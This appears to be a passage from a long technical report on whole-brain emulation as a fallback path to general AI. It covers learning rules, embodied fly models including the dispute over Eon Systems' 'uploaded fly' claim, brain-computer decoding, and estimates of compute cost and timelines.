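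The networks that Lappalainen and colleagues trained raise a similar problem. According to *FlyHack* (2026), explanations of how those networks detect motion depend on which trained copy a researcher examines and how the researcher interferes with it. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) likewise treats a connectome as narrowing the range of plausible models without identifying a single correct one. Building an emulation would require other measurements to choose among the remaining models.

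### Why most models cannot form memories

The fly models of Shiu and colleagues and of Lappalainen and colleagues have fixed synapses, so their connections don't change in response to input. In Liu's mushroom-body model, by contrast, a synapse weakens whenever the sending neuron is active and dopamine reaches the same place. Even this simple form of learning added seven parameters that nobody has measured.

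A human emulation with frozen synapses could use the skills its donor had learned, but it could not remember a new instruction for long. According to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could not manage a project for months.

A wiring diagram records a brain at one moment, so researchers would need several sets of rules to model how its synapses change. Some synapses become stronger or weaker for less than a second after a burst of spikes, and modellers can already describe these changes fairly well. Changes that support lasting memories develop over minutes or hours, and brains grow and remove synapses over days or weeks. These slower changes depend on chemical reactions inside the cell, including the production of new proteins.

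The rules that govern slower changes in synapses are difficult to observe. Researchers would like to watch a particular synapse in a living brain for days, but a destructive scan gives them only one image. They can study living neurons in a dish for longer, but a rule that describes how those cells respond to regular electrical pulses may not hold during normal thought.

According to the memo, learning is also easier to disrupt than immediate behaviour. Many people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, can prevent someone from forming memories. If that is right, an emulation might pass a short conversation test even if its learning rules were badly wrong. An emulation that forgot its work or learned the wrong lesson from every mistake would be useless as a fallback.

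### Three ways to find the rules of learning

According to the memo, researchers need a long list of examples, each recording a neuron's type, its starting state, the signals it received and how it had changed after a certain time. The author suggests three ways to collect this data.

Researchers could try to work backwards from coarse measurements of living brains. The author is very sceptical of this, because each measurement averages the activity of thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

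The more direct method is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and examine their molecules. Each measurement would cost roughly $30–100. A batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, and more funding doesn't shorten that time.

The last method is to simulate the molecules inside a small part of a neuron, such as a spine on one of its dendrites. Each simulation would cost about $20,000 to $2 million on today's graphics processors. Because a simulation would record every step of the change and a laboratory measurement captures only the end, researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than measurements.

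| Measurements | Laboratory experiments, over about a year | Molecular simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | About $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion | Not estimated |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | Not estimated |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion | Not estimated |

The author produced these rough estimates with help from Anthropic's Claude, which wrote most of the appendices that contain them. Nobody has run such a programme. Because each simulation provides more information than an experiment, 10,000 to 100,000 simulations might replace a million experiments. The simulations would cost between $200 million and $200 billion, compared with $100 million for the experiments, so laboratory work looks cheaper unless simulation methods improve a great deal.

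The largest uncertainty is how many measurements researchers need. According to the memo, a million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of what surrounds it. If the rules depend on combinations of cell types and chemicals, the number could exceed 100 million. Even if the measurements cost $10 billion, that would be a tenth of the Asimov Press essay's estimate for a first human connectome. Researchers could also probably reuse most of the rules for other brains.

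Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than whether the measurements apply to a living animal. A neuron in a dish lacks the hormones, sleep and natural activity of a working brain. If those differences matter, even a hundred million precise measurements could fail to show how neurons change in the animal. Researchers would have to put the rules into a model of a whole animal and see whether it learned as the animal does.

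### A test in flies and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no standard tests, and they call for ones that cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference as well as ordinary brain activity. An experiment on flies could combine these with a test of memory:

1. Researchers train each of 20 flies to avoid one of two odours, which they choose at random.
2. They stimulate individual neurons in each fly and record how the rest of the brain responds.
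3. They preserve and scan the same flies, with labels for receptors and other important molecules.
4. A separate team builds a model of each fly from its scan, using rules learned from other flies, and publishes its predictions before seeing the recordings.

To succeed, the models would have to predict each fly's responses about as accurately as one set of recordings from that fly predicts another. They would also have to beat models with scrambled wiring, after the team had put the same effort into tuning both. If at least 18 of the 20 models avoided the odour their own fly had learned to avoid, the team could be confident that the scans had preserved the memories, because guessing would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts. The models would then have to learn to avoid a new odour as quickly as a fly does and remember it for as long.

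The worst result for the fallback claim would be a model that worked only after researchers corrected it with recordings from the same fly. That would mean the scan had missed something essential, and researchers cannot make comparable recordings of a human brain. If better labels and rules repeatedly failed to remove the need for such recordings, forecasters should sharply lower the probability they assign to emulation.

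Success in flies would leave some doubt about people, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated dendrites. Mice are a better guide because their brains contain many of the same cell types as human brains. Researchers could train mice to run a maze, scan their brains and check whether the resulting models took the correct turns, then change the maze and see whether the models learned the new route. This test would require a complete map of a mouse's brain and a simulated body to run the maze.

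## Whether an emulated brain can control a body

A mouse emulation would need a body before it could run a maze, and a human emulation would need at least a way to read, speak or type before it could do a job. Connecting a brain model to a body creates a loop, because the body's movements affect what the brain senses next. Suppose a virtual fly steps on a drop of sugar. Software converts the contact into activity in the taste neurons of the fly's leg, the brain model calculates how that activity spreads, and more software converts the activity of certain output neurons into movement. If the fly stops walking, its leg stays on the sugar and the taste neurons keep firing.

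In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain has inputs I and outputs O. Two more equations describe the loop:

I(t) = E(w(t))

w(t+1) = P(w(t), D(O(t)))

Here w is the state of the body and its surroundings. E encodes that state as neural input, D decodes the brain's output into commands for the body, and P is the physics that moves the body. A connectome helps modellers write the brain's rules, but they usually have to get much of E and D from other sources.

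If an embodied model moves differently from the animal, something is wrong with it. A match is harder to interpret, because a capable enough decoder can produce good behaviour from a poor brain model.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains, released videos of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean simulated dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company mostly combined parts other researchers had already published. The brain is the integrate-and-fire model by Shiu and colleagues, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates forces and contacts.

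The brain model calculates its response to the latest sensory input, then the physics engine calculates the body's next 15 milliseconds of movement. The two then exchange data and repeat the cycle, about 67 times per second. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) gives a real fly's stepping rate as about 11 steps per second and its wingbeat as about 200 beats per second. The brain model could therefore respond about six times during each step, but a fly's wings would beat about three times between exchanges. Eon acknowledges that exchanging data every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

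The software responds to dust by activating touch neurons in the antennae, and to sugar by activating taste neurons on the legs and proboscis. To move the body, it reads a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and another group starts grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron changes the movement.

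The brain model relies on slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, to move the legs. Eon compares the model's few descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do the engine's job, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a March 2026 essay, but Eon's model includes none of them.

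### The claim of an uploaded animal

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly" and called it "a real uploaded animal". Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes the launch announcement, which attributed the fly's behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

Eon is much more careful in its technical post. It calls the activity in the fly's visual system "somewhat decorative", because that activity has little influence on what the fly does. The team had not yet given the body an escape response. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so the fly cannot respond differently to sugar when it is full. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

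Andregg had also cited "91% behavior accuracy". *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a Verge article, reports that neither its writer nor Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, could find an explanation of this figure in Eon's post. If the figure is the 91% that Shiu and colleagues reported for their predictions, it describes the brain model before it was connected to a body.

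Critics mainly object that the behaviour was already built into the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a three-line script: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forwards. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers could turn even badly timed signals into normal steps, so a random signal generator or another animal's brain could appear to act like a fly. The foundation wants modellers to check whether activity inside the model matches activity in a real fly, for example in the circuit that acts as the fly's compass.

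Some of Eon's advisers also had doubts. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked him about it, but said uploading comes in degrees.

The brain model did choose among several behaviours, but these criticisms show that nobody could tell from the video how much it contributed. Outsiders could have tested this by replacing the brain model with a script or a scrambled connectome, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the code that connects the brain to the body. The company nevertheless planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

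### Walking without a fly's brain

A simulated fly can move realistically without a connectome. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains and bodies, describes a simulated fly body that Vaxenburg and colleagues published in 2025. They trained an artificial neural network by trial and error, rewarding it for matching the recorded movements of real flies. The network learned to make the body walk and fly, and a higher-level controller used vision to steer the simulated fly over bumps and trenches.

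*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) takes an intermediate approach by building the fly's connectome into the controller. Training still supplies many of the values that the wiring doesn't specify, so good walking would not show that those values match a real fly's.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made this problem obvious by putting a worm's brain in Vaxenburg's fly body. They connected the body's 148 position and movement sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They trained an artificial network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. They expect that a randomly connected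 network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a model of a worm's brain to a model of a worm's body. In simulated fluid, the model worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. A worm is easier to control than a fly because it moves by bending its body from side to side and cannot fall over.

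### Adding the nerve cord

Two newer studies of flies include the nerve cord that Eon left out. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons without training, using settings that Shiu and colleagues had published. They connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body model. The activity of the leg motor neurons set the step size, but the body model still supplied the gait.

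The flies reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles. When the researchers rewired the network, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing which neurons it connected to, the flies reached 18%. In another test, the researchers turned the flies by 30 degrees at the start. The flies still reached 94% of the sources with sensory feedback, but only 2% when the researchers replayed their earlier movements without it.

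These results look like strong evidence that the wiring can navigate, but the flies turned according to a rule that the researchers had written by hand:

turn ∝ valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The network supplied only the valence, a number that is positive when neurons favouring approach outweigh those favouring avoidance. The valence was 1.41 in the intact network and 0.11 in the rewired one. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome calculates the turn.

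Muñoz Arias rebuilt this model and got a lower score, with intact flies reaching 71% of the sources. When the written navigation rule was off, the flies did no better than a random walk, even though the network still produced the same valence. With the rule on and the valence fixed at 1, flies with intact wiring reached 23.5 of 32 sources and flies with shuffled wiring reached 22.9. In a second connectome, from a male fly, the shuffled networks did better than the intact one. The wiring therefore affected whether the fly approached an odour, but the written rule controlled how it navigated.

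Minnick and colleagues also let some of the synapses change, so that the fly could learn to avoid an odour. All 20 flies reached the odour before training and none did afterwards. However, the flies also learned to avoid it when the researchers sent the punishment signal without the odour. About two-thirds of the neurons that represent odours kept firing even without an odour, so the model could not distinguish the two situations, even though its wiring came from the connectome. The researchers fixed this by reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its connectome value.

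Muñoz Arias ran a harder test of the wiring by connecting the leg motor neurons directly to simulated muscles and motors. Some reflexes worked very well. When something pushed a leg joint, the network resisted, and it still did so in 39 of 40 tests with different muscles or motors. But neither the female nor the male connectome could hold the body up. On average only 1.5 legs stepped at a time, and the fly tipped over.

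Signals from the motor neurons also couldn't keep the model fly in the air on their own. They could power the wings and steer, but in free flight the model tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Only Vaxenburg's trained controller kept it in the air, and the connectome could then steer that controller, turning the fly at about 400 degrees per second.

Reflexes may work better than walking partly because they use short, strong circuits. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* explains that neurons controlling a part of the fly's body mostly get their strongest sensory input from that part, while the connections between the brain and the nerve cord are weaker. Coordinating six legs may depend more on what a wiring diagram leaves out, such as neuromodulators and the true strength of each synapse. The body may also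 be part of the problem, because in free flight Muñoz Arias's model slowed its rotation about four times faster than a real fly does.

In each of these models, the fly walks or flies with the help of a controller that engineers wrote or trained. The first embodied human emulations would probably rely on such controllers too.

### Reading speech and movement from a human brain

Most work at a computer requires language and vision, but not walking. Research on brain-computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in a person's brain to a machine, suggests that engineers could get language out of a working emulation. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues recorded from 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who had largely lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease. Their software turned his attempts to speak into text from a 125,000-word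 vocabulary, with 97.5% of the words correct.

Engineers could read every modelled neuron in an emulation, which would give them far more data than 256 electrodes provide, but calibrating the decoder would be harder. Card's team could ask the man to attempt particular sentences and compare them with his brain activity. An emulation could cooperate like this only if it already understood the request.

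The man's decoder also used a language model to choose likely words. A more powerful language model might turn nearly meaningless activity into fluent answers, much as a trained walking controller can hide the flaws in a poor emulation of a fly brain. Researchers could test for this by scrambling the emulation's wiring, leaving the decoder unchanged, and checking whether the answers stay fluent.

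This risk is smaller for the fallback claim than for early demonstrations. The fallback claim concerns tasks that learned systems have failed to do, so a learned decoder could not be doing them in the emulation's place. But an early emulation might only have to chat or answer simple questions, which language models already do well, and forecasters could easily credit the emulation with the decoder's work.

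### Supplying the senses and the rest of the body

The eyes are separate from the brain, so a brain scan would leave out the retina, which processes images before sending them along roughly a million nerve fibres from each eye. Builders would need a model of the retina that produced the right signals in the right fibres. Hearing may tolerate a much cruder connection. Each ear has about 30,000 auditory nerve fibres, yet many deaf people can understand speech through a cochlear implant with about 20 electrodes. However, they usually need months to adapt to the implant, and an emulation with fixed synapses could not adapt in that way.

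Touch can make a large difference to skilled movement. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) studied a man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. When they also gave him a small amount of artificial feeling by stimulating the part of his brain that handles touch, his median time for moving objects fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. However, he was the only participant, and his brain could learn from practice.

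A scan of the brain alone would omit the spinal cord, which contains the neurons that directly control the muscles of the arms and legs, along with circuits for reflexes and walking. It would include the neurons that control the muscles of the face and tongue, because those are in the brainstem. Builders could scan the cord too, or attach a learned controller to the brain's outgoing signals. Fly studies suggest that a scanned cord might provide reflexes long before it provided coordinated walking.

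Hormones would matter even to an emulation that never moved. A living brain constantly receives chemical signals about hunger, stress, illness and time of day. Zanichelli and colleagues include such signals, along with light and sound, among the inputs that embodiment must supply. For a short test, builders could probably hold many of these chemical signals at comfortable, constant levels. An emulation that had to work for months would also need to tire and recover, unless its builders found another way to provide whatever sleep does for learning.

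Delay matters most for balance. A person who starts to tip over falls faster and faster, roughly according to:

lean after a delay of t ≈ initial lean × e^(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g)

Here l is the height of the body's centre of mass, about 1 metre, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so τ is about 0.32 seconds. The lean would grow by about 17% if the body did not react for 50 milliseconds, and by 87% if it did not react for 200 milliseconds. An emulation running in a distant data centre should therefore leave balance to a fast controller inside the robot. Robot makers such as Figure already separate balance from slower decisions.

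### A virtual body compared with a robot

| | Virtual body | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The world can wait for a slow emulation | The emulation must keep up with real time |
| Touch | Software can calculate contact anywhere on the skin | The robot feels only where it has sensors |
| Physics | Contacts and materials are approximate | Contacts and materials are real |
| Mistakes | Researchers can restart from a saved state | A fall can damage the robot or hurt someone |
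| Useful work | Research, writing, programming and other digital work | Physical work as well |

A virtual body is a better place to start than a robot. If an emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, its builders could slow the virtual world to match, and the emulation would have no way to notice. They could also save its state before each test and try several versions of the encoder and decoder from that same state. They would still need a robot for physical work and to check that the emulation had not come to depend on the simulator's simplified physics.

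An emulation could work at a virtual desk and use ordinary learned controllers whenever it needed a robot. But if learned systems had stalled on physical skill, the emulation would have to coordinate the robot's movements itself, and no connectome has yet done this even for a fly's six legs.

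## What an emulation would cost to run compared with a learned system

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that emulating one human brain at about normal speed would take 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation working at a virtual desk would cost $40,000 an hour to run. The true cost could easily be several times higher, mainly because nobody knows how much data an emulation must keep for each synapse.

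### Counting the operations

A computer advances a brain model in small steps of time. At each step it does some arithmetic for every neuron and every synapse, so the total is:

operations per second = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

The memo applies this to a fairly detailed model, using costs published by Zanichelli and colleagues. Each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and each synapse strengthens or weakens briefly with use. A step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so there are 10,000 steps per second:

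neurons: 10,000 × 86 billion × 345 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 10,000 × 170 trillion × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Replacing every neuron with a much simpler one would therefore save only about 2%.

Most of the work of updating synapses is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so a typical synapse receives nothing for thousands of steps in a row. An event-driven program skips a synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates its change since the last spike all at once. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but happens about once a second instead of 10,000 times.

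With that change, the choice of neuron model matters again. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Izhikevich model, which can also fire in bursts, needs 10 to 40 if run coarsely and sometimes thousands if run accurately. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with one compartment takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and the five-compartment version above takes 3,450. The table assumes that neurons fire once a second and that the simplest neuron takes 40 operations per millisecond.

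| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Total operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse updated at every step | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same neurons, event-driven synapses | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, event-driven synapses | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, fixed synapses that need two operations per spike | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |

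These are ideal figures. According to the memo, event-driven programs would probably cut the total by only a factor of 10 to 50 in practice, because scattered data and messages between chips slow them down. None of the four models includes long-term plasticity, which an emulation would need in order to learn a job. By the memo's estimate, adding it would roughly double both the arithmetic and the data stored for each synapse.

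### Why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, which is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs. About 15 H100s could run at that speed, and together they rent for $30 an hour.

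Carlsmith's figure is for any program that performs as well as a brain, while the larger figure is for a program that copies the brain's mechanisms. A phone can add two numbers in a single operation, but it would need millions of operations to simulate every transistor in an old pocket calculator doing the same sum.

One of Carlsmith's four methods starts from the brain's mechanisms and gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second to reproduce neurons' electrical signals and learning in enough detail to match human performance. The two simplest models in the table fall within that range, and the event-driven detailed model needs about three times its upper limit. Updating idle synapses therefore accounts for a factor of 44 in the difference between the two headline figures, and modelling neurons and synapses in detail accounts for most of the rest.

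A forecaster can't use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the computing power the fallback would need, because a computer that fast would still need the right software. The fallback claim is about cases where nobody has managed to write or train that software.

### From operations to chips

An H100 can do 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000 chips

Nvidia advertises much higher speeds, but the chip reaches them with tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers. A brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to make good use of these circuits.

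Even 209,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If the program read 16 bytes for each synapse at every step, it would have to move 27 exabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the job would take 9 million chips. An event-driven program needs about 11 petabytes a second, which 3,600 chips could supply at full speed. But scattered reads usually reach only 10–30% of full speed, so a realistic number is 12,000 to 36,000 chips.

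The remaining problem is where to keep the data. The program cannot know which neurons will fire next, so it needs quick access to every synapse. The memo puts the data at 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

Without compression, an emulation would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. The memo's 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so its author assumes that engineers can compress the data to fit by storing many values less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses.

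The count of 170 trillion synapses may also be too low. That is about 2,000 per neuron, whereas the Asimov Press essay implies 3,000 to 6,000. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) treats 35 trillion connections as roughly a tenth of those in the human cortex, which would give the cortex alone 350 trillion. If that figure is right, the memory and its cost would at least double.

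Simpler neurons barely reduce the memory an emulation needs. The last model in the table needs fewer than 60 chips for its arithmetic, but storing a four-byte address and a two-byte strength for each of 170 trillion synapses would take a petabyte, the memory of nearly 13,000 chips.

### How fast an emulation could run

To run in real time, the chips must finish each 0.1-millisecond simulation step within 100 microseconds, including the time to exchange spikes. If a human brain emulation were split across 20,000 chips, each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per step for arithmetic. At five times human speed, each step could last 20 microseconds, leaving about nine for everything else. At ten times human speed, each step could last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

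Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic but not the time a message takes to cross the machine. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as one round trip across the network. The memo therefore gives an estimated upper limit of about five times human speed. Its communication requirement may be slightly too strict, since signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds to arrive, so distant chips might not need to exchange spikes at every step.

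Large simulations have run much more slowly than this. Golosio and colleagues modelled patches of 32 areas of macaque cortex, with one graphics processor (GPU) for each area. The model had 4.13 million neurons and took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity. To run a human brain at five times normal speed, engineers would need to make a network 20,000 times larger run 75 times faster.

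In large networks of simple neurons, the main delay comes from sending information about which neurons have fired to other chips. The software used by Golosio and colleagues gives each chip a stand-in for every neuron on another chip that connects to its own neurons. When a neuron fires, its chip sends a short message to the chips that have a stand-in for it, and they pass the spike on to their own neurons. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip would reduce this traffic, but users of the software must arrange the neurons themselves. Brains suit this approach because only a limited fraction of their neurons send signals to distant areas.

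### The largest simulations so far

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | About 52 trillion | Extrapolated from an MRI scan |
| Test network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Random |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku supercomputer | About 10 million | 26 billion | Biological data |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Biological data |

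The Fudan model of 2024 is the only one in the table with as many neurons as a human brain. According to the Asimov Press essay, it ran at 1/120th of normal speed. At that speed, a 160-hour working month would take more than two years to simulate.

Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain, the software behind the Fudan work, does not store individual synapses. This saves a great deal of memory, but it also means a model cannot learn by adjusting them.

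In early 2026, news outlets reported that a German project might soon match the human cortex. According to Futurism, a team led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre planned to combine models of smaller brain regions on the supercomputer JUPITER. The team had reportedly shown that the machine could run a network with 20 billion neurons, the number in the human cortex.

Golosio, Diesmann and others claim less in the paper behind the report. The figures of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses are a projection of what JUPITER could handle. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons, about 1% of the projected number, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To estimate the needs of networks too large to run, they had four GPUs each build its share of the network and measured the time and memory this took, without simulating any activity.

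The wiring in the test was random, which made it easier to build because two chips can compute the same random connections from a shared starting number without exchanging data. A real connectome has to be loaded from a file, and the researchers leave doing this efficiently for complete connectomes to future work. They also haven't yet developed a way to add and remove synapses across many GPUs while a simulation runs, which a faithful emulation would need because brains rewire themselves.

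By the memo's estimate, one compressed emulation would need a computer about the size of JUPITER. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* calls JUPITER the most powerful supercomputer in Europe. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a climate model that ran on 20,480 of its processors. These are a newer type than the H100, so the comparison is rough.

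Simulations with more biological detail include far fewer neurons. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that a model on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer recreates the structure of real neurons across 86 connected regions. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as that model.

### What an hour of work would cost

The memo's assumed cost for a senior office worker is $200 an hour. At human speed, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost 200 times as much. If it ran five times faster on the same chips, each hour of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the worker's cost. An emulation that needed eight hours of sleep in every 24 would also use the chips while asleep, which would add half to the cost of each waking hour.

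This comparison understates the emulation's cost, because the $40,000 covers only chip rental and leaves out the scan and the research behind it, whereas the wage is nearly the full cost of the work. It also understates the emulation's potential value, because a company could copy an exceptional engineer whose time was worth much more than $200 an hour, or run the copy quickly to meet an urgent deadline.

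Learned systems look cheaper still. The memo gives the price of leading models as $10–30 per million tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, so generating one costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that spent three hours writing it at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

That ratio is misleading because a person's three hours include reading, planning and redrafting, while the few cents pay for only one draft. If a model used 3 million tokens to research and revise the document, the tokens would cost $30 to $90, and the emulation would be only a few thousand times more expensive. The prices also aren't directly comparable because a developer can serve many customers with one copy of a language model, whose connections stay the same, while each emulation that learned would have to store its own changing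 synapses.

Comparing hardware avoids some of these problems. At 8 to 16 chips per copy, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model. If future models needed 100 chips per copy, the same hardware could still run 200 copies.

These comparisons with AI matter little for the fallback claim, which assumes that learned systems cannot do the work. In that case, an emulation would compete with a person who costs $200 an hour, so even if researchers built general AI by copying a brain, employers might have little reason to use it. The supply of computing power would also limit its use. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of it could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% could run 20.

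### Whether the cost could fall

To match a $200 wage at human speed, an emulation would have to run on 100 chips at today's rental prices. Cheaper chips would eventually make up the difference, but only after the price of computing had halved seven or eight times. Engineers could also lower the cost by changing the model or the hardware.

Storing a number in 16 bits instead of 32 keeps about three decimal digits, which is enough for most synapse data. It may be too coarse for a neuron close to its firing threshold, or for learning that builds up through many tiny changes. According to the memo, lower precision would reduce the total from 5 petabytes to 3.5. If the values used in learning had to stay at 32 bits, the total would be about 4.5 petabytes, enough to fill 56,000 chips.

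A brain has many weak synapses and relatively few strong ones, so engineers might prune the weakest 50–90% and reduce the memory by a factor of 2 to 10. Nobody has validated this in a biologically detailed brain model. It is also risky for an emulation that has to learn, since a synapse that is weak today might become important later. The memo's figure of 20,000 chips already assumes moderate pruning, so reducing it again for that pruning would count the same saving twice.

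**Different hardware.** Golosio and colleagues were able to move some of their data from GPU memory to the computer's ordinary memory. This slowed the simulation, but they estimated that only this arrangement would fit a network spread over 4,096 nodes with four GPUs each. Leonardo has 3,456 nodes. Chips designed for brain simulation could go further by placing memory next to the circuits that use it and leaving out the tensor cores. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows far more efficient machines than today's. But Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still needs to develop designs that overcome the limits on memory and communication, and none of the simulations in the table above used brain-like chips.

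The largest saving might come from distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to match the emulation. If the network needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second and fitted in the memory of 15 chips, it would cost $30 an hour to run, well below the $200 wage.

An emulation would be a much better teacher than a living person, because engineers could read the activity of every neuron and repeat any moment as often as they liked. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a separate network for each one on its inputs and outputs. Behaviour alone would give them far less information per hour of observation. The memo's author guesses that copying a few seconds of behaviour would be fairly cheap compared with building the emulation, but could not estimate the cost of capturing how a person's memories and beliefs change over months.

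To produce examples of long-term change, the engineers would need long runs of the emulation, and one year of experience at human speed would cost about $350 million on 20,000 chips. At five times human speed, the same year of experience would cost $70 million and take about ten weeks. They could spread this cost over thousands of copies of the distilled network, so distillation might be worth the money even if running the original emulation never was.

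A network distilled from an emulation would itself be a learned system. Like brain imitation, it could help only if other learned systems had failed because they lacked the right training data. If artificial networks could not do the work at all, employers would have to pay for the full emulation.

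## When an emulation could exist, and which failures of learned systems it would cover

The value of emulation as a fallback depends on when it arrives as well as whether it is possible. If learned systems reached general AI in 2035, an emulation in 2070 would add nothing to the chance of reaching it. Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125, partly because forecasters define emulation differently.

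### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

The earliest dates come from Max Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he says an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could exist within three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could also take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay the human one until almost 2100 at the latest.

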